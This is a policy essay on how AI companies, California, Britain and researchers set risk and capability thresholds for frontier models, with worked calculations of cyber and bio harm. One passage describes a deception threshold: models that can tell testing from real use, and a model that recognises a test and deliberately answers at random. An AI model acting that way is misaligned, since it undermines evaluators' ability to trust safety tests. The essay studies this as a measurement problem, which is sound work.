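California's penalty for breaking one's own framework applies to the framework a company publishes to comply with SB 53. If Anthropic makes a promise only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the state can't use that penalty when Anthropic breaks it, though it might act if the company made misleading statements about the promise. OpenAI's division between a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework raises the same issue. Companies can be ambitious in the voluntary document and cautious in the legal one. This is better than being cautious in both, but it makes the most ambitious promises harder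 to enforce.

### Britain's missing definition

In January 2026 a member of parliament asked the British government whether it had a defined threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger action. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the answer from Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the technology department. He named no threshold. He said that four other parts of government, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, managed the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that his department did not set thresholds in their areas. One of those four may have a secret threshold. But the technology department's head had promised in Seoul that countries would set thresholds together.

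The UK parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, the first of which is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee argues that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to parliament and informed by researchers. This is close to the reverse of the Seoul commitments, which left these decisions to companies, with advice from governments.

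Other gaps on the committee's list would be hard to close without closing the first. The committee points out that Britain has no power to restrict or halt the release of a model. If ministers obtained that power, they would need to know when to use it, and companies would want to know in advance. The committee also warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when public and company assessments of a model differ. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but is not a regulator, so it could conclude that a model was too dangerous and have no way to stop its release.

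The committee recognises that a national definition would have limited reach, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. It has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It also wants regulation to become more flexible as the technology changes. Flexibility can conflict with a defined limit, but Parliament could avoid this by setting a fixed level of acceptable risk and letting regulators update the tests that show whether a model is within it.

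The prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles on 30 November, in an exchange with MPs that the committee's chair published as a transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They were human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to control them. He called the principles a "line in the sand" but presented them as the start of an international conversation, and none specifies at what point a government should intervene.

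### The White House accord

The US government has chosen to rely on companies' internal controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Basu summed up the terms for Axios as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also agreed to protect against models gaining unintended access to other systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

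The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. All had already signed the Seoul commitments (SpaceX through xAI), although Nvidia joined only in February 2025. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

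Independent auditors could make a real difference, because companies have mostly judged their own compliance until now. But what they can establish will depend on the standards. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. If the new standards cover only procedures, an auditor could confirm that an AI company had tested its model, compared the result with the threshold it had set for itself and obtained the right signatures, but would have no basis for objecting that the threshold was too high.

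## Can outsiders calculate a threshold?

Outsiders can calculate a threshold, but so far they have had to guess most of the inputs. According to the fullest attempt, from July 2026, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, access would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic and see how much the answer depends on a few assumptions.

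### What other industries accept

Regulators in older industries often set limits on how likely a disaster can be, and Koessler and colleagues collected examples. In US aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. Between two such limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

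An AI company could not simply copy one of these numbers. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly probability of anywhere from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. A limit also means little without a list of the dangers it covers. The US space industry once had separate limits of 30 in 1 million each for the debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in 1 million for all three, close to the previous total of 90. An AI company with separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have to make each one stricter than a single limit for everything to keep the total risk the same.

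Most regulators appear to have borrowed their limits from other industries. Maritime regulators, for example, used company revenue to estimate how much society benefits from aviation for each death it causes, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

Once a company or regulator has chosen a limit on risk, it can work backwards to a capability threshold. Suppose the limit is an increase of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack, and analysts expect one serious attempt every ten years. A model could then raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by no more than 0.1 percentage points:

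0.1 attempts per year × 0.001 = 1 in 10,000 per year

The company would set its capability threshold at the test result where a model starts to give that much help. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that was. Leaving out the likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance if few criminals could access the model.

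They don't recommend letting the risk limit decide releases by itself. Accident data is scarce, and knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A strict rule would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that none can easily steer the overall estimate. Exceeding the limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests.

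This is sensible advice while the estimates are poor, but it gives companies a lot of discretion. A company could find that its capability threshold allows too much risk and keep the threshold anyway, either because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. A regulator would have to judge whether those reasons were good.

### Twenty-five percentage points

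Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to write the thresholds themselves. Their paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, came out in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. It covers eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and mass unemployment.

Raman and colleagues' main principle is to set "good, not perfect" thresholds now and to err on the side of safety. They argue that a threshold should sit well below the level at which harm becomes severe, and that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, since people can often get around them. But they don't want a threshold so low that any detectable uplift counts as intolerable, because that would punish companies for testing carefully. They also argue that companies should not set risk tolerances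 alone, citing a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

Most of their own thresholds use words rather than numbers. For weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. Their examples of how to make other thresholds more precise leave the numbers blank, such as an "x%" increase in the reach of misinformation.

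Under the weapons threshold, a model presents an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The same limit applies if testers instead rate the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan.

Raman and colleagues justify the 25-point figure in a footnote, where they provisionally treat it as roughly equivalent to a "Yellow Line" that Anthropic had used for such weapons. They place it below Anthropic's "Red Line", at which a non-expert reaches the level of an expert. So the best-known number proposed outside the industry is based on a company's threshold. Anthropic's line also referred to accuracy, and a plan that is 25 points more accurate isn't necessarily 25 points more likely to work, since one remaining mistake could ruin it.

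The limit is measured in percentage points, so a model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 25% would stay just below it. The limit is also the same however many people try. In the example with one attempt every ten years, a rise of 25 points would add 1 in 40 to the yearly chance of an attack, 250 times the assumed limit. If attempts were a thousand times rarer, the risk added by the same rise would be well within that assumed limit. Raman and colleagues chose to limit uplift because they consider the likelihood of such attacks too hard to estimate. That is a fair reason, but it makes 25 points a capability threshold, and nobody has worked out how much risk it allows.

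The paper's second number, for deception, is more tentative. A model would reach the threshold if it could correctly tell testing from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there was strong evidence that its goals were safe. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Once a model reached 60%, developers could no longer rely on many of their other tests.

How well this works depends on the number of questions. A model that guessed at random would score 60% or more about a quarter of the time on a test of 20 questions, but only about 3% of the time on a test of 100. Raman and colleagues advise a larger sample whenever the margin of error includes the threshold, which would mostly solve this problem. They have no solution for a model that recognises the test and answers at random on purpose.

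A year later, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the same group (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) said that thresholds should be quantitative, even when the numbers are uncertain. They proposed calculating risk with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives, and demonstrated the idea on phishing. They didn't propose a single definitive threshold.

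### How to calculate added harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, went furthest in quantifying thresholds. It aimed to set a common minimum standard for all companies and a shared way of measuring it, so that outsiders could compare companies. Any company could still choose a stricter limit.

For crimes that people commit with a model's help, they begin with the harm from each type of crime:

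harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They estimate this with AI and without it, subtract, and add up the differences:

added harm = harm with AI − harm without AI

Finally, they adjust the result for how widely the company releases the model:

added harm under a given release = exposure × added harm with public access

Exposure is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. It is lower if only approved customers can, and higher if the company publishes the model's weights, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The same model can therefore be acceptable under one form of release but not another, a difference that a threshold based only on capability would not reflect.

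Fraud by business email shows how the sum works. Anterola and colleagues assume 2 million attempts a year without AI, of which 17% succeed at an average cost of $250,000:

2,000,000 × 0.17 × $250,000 = $85 billion

They then assume that a model at the level of Mythos Preview leads to 15% more attempts, and that 20% of those extra attempts succeed:

300,000 × 0.20 × $250,000 = $15 billion

The added harm from this type of fraud is therefore $15 billion a year. Across ten types of crime, the total is $67.9 billion.

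This method counts only the extra attempts and assumes that people already committing fraud get no better at it, which seems unlikely if they can use the same model. If the success rate of their 2 million attempts also rose from 17% to 20%, the added harm from email fraud would double to $30 billion. Applying the higher success rate to existing attempts for every type of crime in which the extra attempts succeed more often than the old ones would bring the total to about $164 billion.

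### From $68 billion to 1.5%

The next step is to choose how much added harm to accept. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year, a figure they take from Californian law. The highest acceptable exposure is then:

$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

A company would have to remove about 98.5% of the harm that would follow from public access. Admitting only 1.5% of customers wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because the harm depends on who those customers are. Fifty carefully chosen hospitals and banks might cause almost no harm, while the same number of criminals with false papers could cause a lot.

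The $67.9 billion depends on the total annual cost of cybercrime without AI, which Anterola and colleagues put at $500 billion. Their source gives a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Halving the $500 billion estimate would halve the added harm and double the acceptable exposure. The last row of the table follows from the other rows, which are Anterola and colleagues' results.

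| | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added harm, published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Added harm, public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Added harm, public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Added harm, approved customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
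| Added harm, company staff only | Below $0.01 billion | Below $0.01 billion | Below $0.01 billion |
| **Highest exposure that keeps added harm under $1 billion** | **7.4%** | **1.5%** | **0.74%** |

The limit therefore varies tenfold within the source's plausible range. Anterola and colleagues describe the range as a few tenths of a percent to a few percent, which understates the top end.

The added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion in every column, by a factor of at least 13. This is the firmest conclusion, because only large errors would overturn it. The conclusion that harm stays below $1 billion when access is limited to approved customers is much less secure. The harm would reach $1 billion if exposure were a little over three times the assumed level at the central baseline, or 1.6 times at the highest.

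### What is measured and what is guessed

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of the values in the calculation are "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting estimates rather than measurements.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $500 billion of cybercrime a year without AI | An outside estimate from surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and from spending on security |
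| Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs | Measured by Britain's AI Security Institute |
| How the $500 billion divides among ten types of crime | Guess, adjusted so that the parts add up to the total |
| How many more attempts AI causes, from 2% to 20% | Guess |
| How often the extra attempts succeed, for eight of the ten types | Guess |
| Exposure under each form of release | Guess |
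| Benefit to defenders from using the same model | Set to zero |

Even the baseline is an estimate. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from crime in 2024, but many victims never report, and the figure covers mainly the United States.

The test result has little effect on the total. It supplies the success rate for only two types of crime, which account for $18 billion of the $67.9 billion. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 runs out of 10, and at that success rate the total would be $55.9 billion. For a model that failed every run, the total would still be $49.9 billion, and the highest acceptable exposure would rise only from 1.5% to 2%. Most of the total comes from the assumption that AI increases ordinary fraud and simple intrusions, which the simulated attack doesn't test. A regulator who used this calculation to decide which models needed restrictions would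 restrict nearly all of them.

Estimates of the success rate also conflict. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for each stage of a comparable attack and got 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulation. They don't explain the difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion, so the main conclusion would still hold. But the success rate is the best-measured input, so a sevenfold disagreement over it is reason to doubt the others too.

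Leaving out defenders raises the total, because the same model could help companies find and repair weaknesses or help banks spot fraud. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from the simpler crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, the total for public access would still be $18.25 billion, far above the $1 billion limit.

Better evidence on exposure would be the most useful addition, because exposure determines whether a company may release a model to approved customers. An auditor could measure how often false identities pass the company's checks, users get around the safeguards and thieves take over customers' accounts. The 1.5% would give the auditor an uncertain target. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", and writing 1.5% into a rule would be a mistake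 while the plausible range runs from below 1% to above 7%.

### A year of fraud or one disaster?

California applies the $1 billion limit to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with the expected harm from a year of separate crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and say they use the figure only as a rough reference point.

About 73% of the added harm comes from the simpler crimes, which are numerous but individually small. The $15 billion from email fraud consists of 60,000 cases at $250,000 each, and none would come close to meeting the legal definition of a catastrophe.

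Their figures can also answer the question that the law asks. Only two of the ten types of crime have an average cost of $1 billion or more per success. For those two, the assumed numbers of extra attempts and their success rates give the following yearly chance of an additional disaster:

(1.2 × 0.002) + (0.24 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0026, or about 1 in 380

This assumes that every incident causes the average harm for its type, and the inputs are among the least certain in the paper. But someone would need a probability of this kind to decide whether a risk of catastrophe is "material". The expected harm from these disasters is less than $10 million a year, a tiny part of the $67.9 billion.

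The better comparison depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to limit a model's total damage, counting 60,000 frauds makes sense. But the Seoul commitments concern severe risks, and a limit that depends mostly on ordinary fraud would direct companies' attention to a different problem. Anterola and colleagues could have avoided the difficulty by proposing one limit for yearly losses and another for the chance of a single disaster, as regulators elsewhere often do for individual deaths and mass accidents.

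### One success in ten

For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler minimum threshold instead of the 1.5%. A model would need stronger safeguards once it can complete the 32-step simulated attack from start to finish. They argue that this threshold would hold even if all the dollar figures were wrong, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have crossed the threshold in April 2026, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to add safeguards at the same time.

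The proposal fixes the computing budget for the test, since models succeed more often when they can work longer. It also requires testers to choose the number of runs in advance and report the success rate as a range. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the range is 3% to 56%. The model crosses the threshold if the bottom of the range is above zero.

This last rule should prevent one lucky run from settling the matter, but it doesn't. With the statistical method they chose, the bottom of the range is above zero as soon as a model succeeds once. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 runs:

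1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

In 100 runs, the chance would be over 99%. Two testers who used different numbers of runs could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model, so a common threshold would have to specify the number of runs. That number is easy to add, and the proposal is still far more exact than most companies' definitions. Anyone with access to the model and the test could apply it.

A threshold set at the first completed attack lacks a link to harm. Completing the attack for the first time is a clear change in what models can do, but that doesn't establish that the risk was acceptable before or unacceptable after. The dollar calculation doesn't establish this either, because it gives almost the same result for models on either side of the threshold.

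### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons, counting casualties instead of dollars, and decided they could not defend any figure. They assigned no value to the number of attempts or the harm per successful attempt.

Calculating a threshold for biological attacks is hard because sophisticated ones have been so rare in modern times that all three parts of the formula are hypothetical. Researchers can ask experts for estimates but can't check those estimates against actual attacks. Estimates for cybercrime are also weak, but crime surveys and insurance claims could eventually correct them.

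Tests don't fill the gap either, because their results are still ambiguous. In Anthropic's trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio was 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just below the 2 that Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

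Anterola and colleagues describe the evidence that a threshold would need, but they do not give a threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates and their uncertainty. Under a cautious reading of the results, a model would cross the threshold if its help at the stages that now stop most people raised the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two.

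In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) had already estimated how much AI could increase the risk of individuals or very small groups deliberately starting an epidemic. In the report's scenario, future AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion.

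The estimate of 14,000 deaths is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and made their own estimates, whose median was 8,000 deaths. That is reassuringly close, but the reviewers had seen the same model and evidence, and their range was just as wide.

Righetti's estimate is still useful for testing the other proposals. Raman and colleagues would tolerate any rise below 25 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success. Righetti's scenario involves a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of graduates with one necessary skill. The measures differ, but if a 10-point rise could mean thousands of additional deaths a year, a 25-point limit may be less cautious than Raman and colleagues intended.

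How acceptable the estimated risk looks also depends on which limit is borrowed from another industry. Shared among the world's roughly 8 billion people, 12,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 1.5 in 1 million per person. That is slightly above the 1 in 1 million that many regulators use for individuals, and far below the level that the British nuclear industry treats as unacceptable. But limits on accidents that kill many people at once are much stricter. Even the most lenient regulators in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite accept a yearly chance of only 1 in 1 million for an accident that kills 1,000, while Righetti's scenario has a chance of about 1 in 100 for an epidemic that could kill millions. Even with a better model of the risk, someone would still have to decide which comparison matters.

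### A threshold based on speed

Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating the harm from automated AI research because there is no single path to a disaster and no precedent. They looked instead for a limit that the leading companies had already accepted in some form, and settled on AI progress at five times its previous pace for at least three months.

OpenAI's threshold already refers to a fivefold pace for "several months", and Anthropic's to a doubled pace for a year. If "several" means three and both companies start from the same trend, the two thresholds involve the same amount of extra progress:

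OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is vague enough to fit.

To measure the pace, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They tried it on Mythos Preview, with a version of the index that Anthropic had published. Mythos scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about four and a half months earlier:

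(161 − 145) / 134 days × 365 ≈ 43.6 points per year

Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pace had been:

(138 − 122) / 357 days × 365 ≈ 16.4 points per year

Anthropic's progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, so the result is approximate, but a small error would not change the conclusion.

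An outsider can do this calculation in a few minutes with public data, an advantage over every other threshold for automated research. But the rule has a gap, because a company could progress at four times its old pace for a year without reaching the limit of five. It would gain three years of extra progress, three times as much as Anthropic's threshold requires. Anterola and colleagues chose the least demanding version so that no company would have grounds to refuse it. A limit on extra progress, such as 12 months' worth within any one year, would have closed this gap and fitted both companies' thresholds.

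The index also can't show why progress sped up. A company might have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues argue that a sharp acceleration would deserve attention whatever its cause. Like OpenAI's own measure, the index lags, because a new model's score reflects the work done to build it, before the model could help with research.

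## Why do the companies' answers differ so much?

One company gives a death toll, another a test score and a third only the phrase "meaningful uplift", for several reasons. The Seoul text made much of this variety possible by letting each company decide what kind of limit to set. Immature science best explains why probabilities are missing, but not why companies rarely give reasons for their thresholds. The lack of reasons fits better with a wish to keep their options open. Even perfect science would not settle how much danger to impose on other people, which is a political choice.

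These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The science is immature | Everyone struggles to estimate probabilities, including researchers with no product to sell, but companies are precise where older fields supply a method |
| Companies prefer discretion | Companies are vague about promises that could cost them something, even where precision would be easy |
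| Accepting risk is a political choice | Limits differ even in fields with good measurements, and people dispute who should set them |
| Companies are answering different questions | Companies use different kinds of limit, and their answers converge once a rule fixes the question |

### The science is immature

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes what researchers cannot yet do. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and covers cyberattacks, weapons and some of the ways people could lose control of AI. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the paper reports no consensus on what the state of the art is.

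The basic difficulty is that a test can show that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with reactors. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study broke a catastrophic failure into smaller failures of equipment and people, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. This method works well when engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, but nobody can write such a list for a model that people use for almost anything.

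Even with a complete list, analysts would need to know how the steps of an attack are related. Suppose an attack has three steps, and novices with a model's help succeed at each one in 1 case out of 10. If success at one step has no bearing on success at the next, the chance of completing the attack is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

If tests show that 1 in 10 novices can manage each of the three steps in an attack, and the steps are independent, the chance that a novice manages all three is 1 in 1,000. If the novices who manage the first step always manage the other two, the chance is 1 in 10. Most current risk models assume that the steps are independent, although an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Replacing that assumption with evidence is a lot of work, because a risk model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten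 inputs has 45.

Researchers also have little to check their estimates against. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes being estimated haven't happened, and the estimates are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test individual links, for example by comparing the predicted uplift with the results of a trial in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with a model's help. But as attackers start using AI routinely, it will be harder to find out how well they would have done without it.

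Several of the paper's authors develop risk models, so they stand to benefit from more research of this kind. Their account of the problems is still credible because many of them affect the authors' own methods.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the risk thresholds in companies' frameworks are "often implicit". If a company delays a model, for instance, it has evidently judged the risk too high, but readers have to infer the limit from that decision. The update connects this with a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk, linking a model's abilities to it and choosing suitable safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. These findings are not fully independent of the workshop paper or of SaferAI's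 ratings, since SaferAI's Malcolm Murray contributed to all of them.

SaferAI's scores support the immaturity explanation. Every company scored low on risk analysis, and so would a company that copied the best practice on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company combining the industry's best practices would score 74% for measures against theft of a model but only 40% for measures against misuse. Companies can borrow methods from ordinary cybersecurity to prevent theft, but they have much less to borrow when they try to stop customers from misusing a model.

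But immaturity can't explain everything that is missing. SaferAI gave G42 90% and OpenAI 10% for specifying how well models should be secured at each level of danger, although both companies could have drawn on the same security standards. OpenAI scored low because it did not state what security would be sufficient.

A company doesn't need new science to explain how it chose a threshold. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five leading companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the frameworks generally lacked explicit justifications. Anthropic, which was among the clearest, explained that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Other companies could have written a similarly short explanation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*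 (2025), which proposed the standard that SaferAI later used for its ratings, observed that companies' early policies generally did not refer to the risk management literature.

### What experts think of the methods

Doubts about the methods are widespread. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a project involving the OECD and the University of Oxford. In September and October 2024, experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts in government, business, universities and civil society, 166 took part. A separate public consultation had 45 participants.

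The experts gave an average score of 1.23 to the statement that a lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate. They gave an average of 1.21 to a similar statement about capability thresholds and the limitations of model tests.

People in the private sector were less worried about the tests' limitations than the other experts, with an average of 0.67 compared with 1.46. One might expect the opposite if companies avoided precise thresholds mainly because they distrusted the tests. People in the private sector also slightly disagreed that companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, an idea that the other experts supported.

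This is only weak evidence against the immaturity explanation. The private sector includes many businesses that don't develop advanced AI. The averages Schuett and colleagues give for this group are all exact twelfths, which suggests the comparison included only about a dozen people from the private sector.

### Companies prefer discretion

If companies want to keep their options open, they will probably use the vaguest wording where a firm promise could be expensive. Pausing development is the clearest example. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks qualify their commitments to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

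Some companies also became vaguer about matters that involve no scientific uncertainty, such as who reviews their decisions and whether they will contact the police. Google DeepMind named three internal councils that could review its decisions in version 2.0 of its framework, but referred only to an "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0. xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in its draft framework, but wrote in the final version that it "may notify" them.

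Some of these changes could have innocent explanations. A company might reorganise its committees, or simplify a public document while making its internal rules stricter. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that outsiders can't tell whether a change is innocent when the company gives no reasons for it.

Legal liability gives companies another reason to be vague. Suppose a company published an estimate that its new model had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a disaster, then released it. If the disaster happened, the victims' lawyers could use the estimate to argue that the company had known about the danger. A company that had promised only to keep risk at an "acceptable" level might be easier to defend. Workshop participants raised a similar concern about disclosing risks before anyone has a way to reduce them. They suggested legal protection for companies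 and researchers that disclose such risks in good faith.

Fines under California's SB 53 add to this incentive, but they can't explain the original wording, because most of the frameworks came out by February 2025, more than seven months before the bill became law.

A desire for discretion doesn't explain why companies avoid numerical thresholds for biological risk. Anterola and colleagues had no model to release and wanted quantitative thresholds, but they couldn't support one for biological weapons either. A company may welcome the freedom of not setting a number, but its scientific reason can still be true.

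Experts outside the companies are not especially keen on numbers either. In the survey, the statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least use ranges of numbers, had an average score of only 0.62. About 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it, the highest proportion for any statement. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored 1.56, the highest average in the survey. A company could meet that demand with a threshold in words, as long as it came with a clear test. The survey therefore partly supports using words instead of numbers, provided that outsiders can check whether a threshold has been met.

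### Accepting risk is a political choice

Suppose researchers solved every problem in the workshop paper and could tell a company that releasing its model would add a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The company still wouldn't know whether it should release the model. That depends on how people value the benefits, who would receive them, who would be in danger and whether those people had any say.

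In older industries, regulators' limits for accidents of the same size differ enormously by industry and country, even though many regulators have decades of accident data. So AI companies would probably choose different limits even if they agreed about the risk.

The surveyed experts disagreed more with "Thresholds should be set solely by AI companies" than with any of the other 97 statements, giving it an average score of −1.43. They also opposed leaving thresholds to companies for now and handing them to governments later (−1.03), although that is close to how things have worked since Seoul. They mildly opposed governments setting thresholds alone (−0.42) and favoured panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

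One reason is distrust of the companies' incentives. The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

The experts gave much less guidance on how a panel should choose a number. Expert opinion, limits from other industries, and weighing costs against benefits all received moderate support, with scores of about 0.6. The experts were neutral about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. These methods could easily lead to different limits, so a panel would still have to choose between them, though it would have more legitimacy than a company.

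The choice of respondents may also have skewed the results towards panels. Many respondents already advise international bodies on AI, and panels would probably include people like them. Respondents wanted input from academic and research institutions (1.43) far more than from the general public (0.66). Schuett and colleagues carried out the survey before most companies had published a framework, so respondents were not judging the thresholds that followed.

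A company may reasonably hesitate to choose a risk limit because it lacks a mandate, but this is a poor reason to keep the limit private. Whenever a company releases a capable model, it accepts some risk on behalf of other people, whether or not it publishes a figure. A company uneasy about this could publish a provisional limit and ask the public and regulators to comment. SaferAI found almost no evidence in the companies' frameworks that they had sought advice on how much risk to accept.

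This explanation also applies to only part of each threshold. How many deaths are intolerable is a political question, but whether a model can "significantly help" a novice make a weapon is largely technical once someone has decided how much help is significant. Companies are often vague about that too.

### The Seoul text let companies answer different questions

The Seoul commitments let companies define their own thresholds, and they did so in very different ways. Many frameworks sort models or risks into tiers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that the tiers have different purposes.

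| Company | What distinguishes one tier from another |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm or create new ones |
| Cohere | How likely and how severe a harm would be in a particular context |
| G42 | How strong the safeguards need to be |
| Nvidia | How thoroughly staff must document the risk and who must approve it |

A "high" rating at OpenAI can't be converted into a "high" rating at Cohere because the two companies use their ratings to answer different questions.

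Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Schuett and colleagues note that some organisations use "risk threshold" and "capability threshold" interchangeably. When the OECD announced the project, it used "risk thresholds" as a general term that also covered limits on computing power. Even international standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the standard for medical devices defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

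California's law helps test this explanation because it defined how much harm counts as catastrophic. OpenAI and xAI had previously chosen very different death tolls, but they and Anthropic adopted essentially the legal definition in the frameworks they wrote to comply with the law. This doesn't prove that they had changed their minds, since they were following the law, but it shows that they could agree on a severity without any scientific advance. They did not agree on a probability, which the law did not set.

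The Seoul text allowed the companies' answers to differ, but it isn't the main reason they do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had different frameworks when they signed, and the drafters may have kept the definition broad to accommodate them. The text also can't explain differences within a single company's framework. Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether a company's tiers for different dangers, such as biological weapons and automated AI research, represent the same level of risk. Each company wrote all its own tiers, so it could have made them consistent if it had known how to compare the risks.

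The text was also quite specific about some things that companies left out, including an explanation of how they had decided on their thresholds. A company can cite the broad definition to defend an unusual kind of threshold, but it still has to give its reasons.

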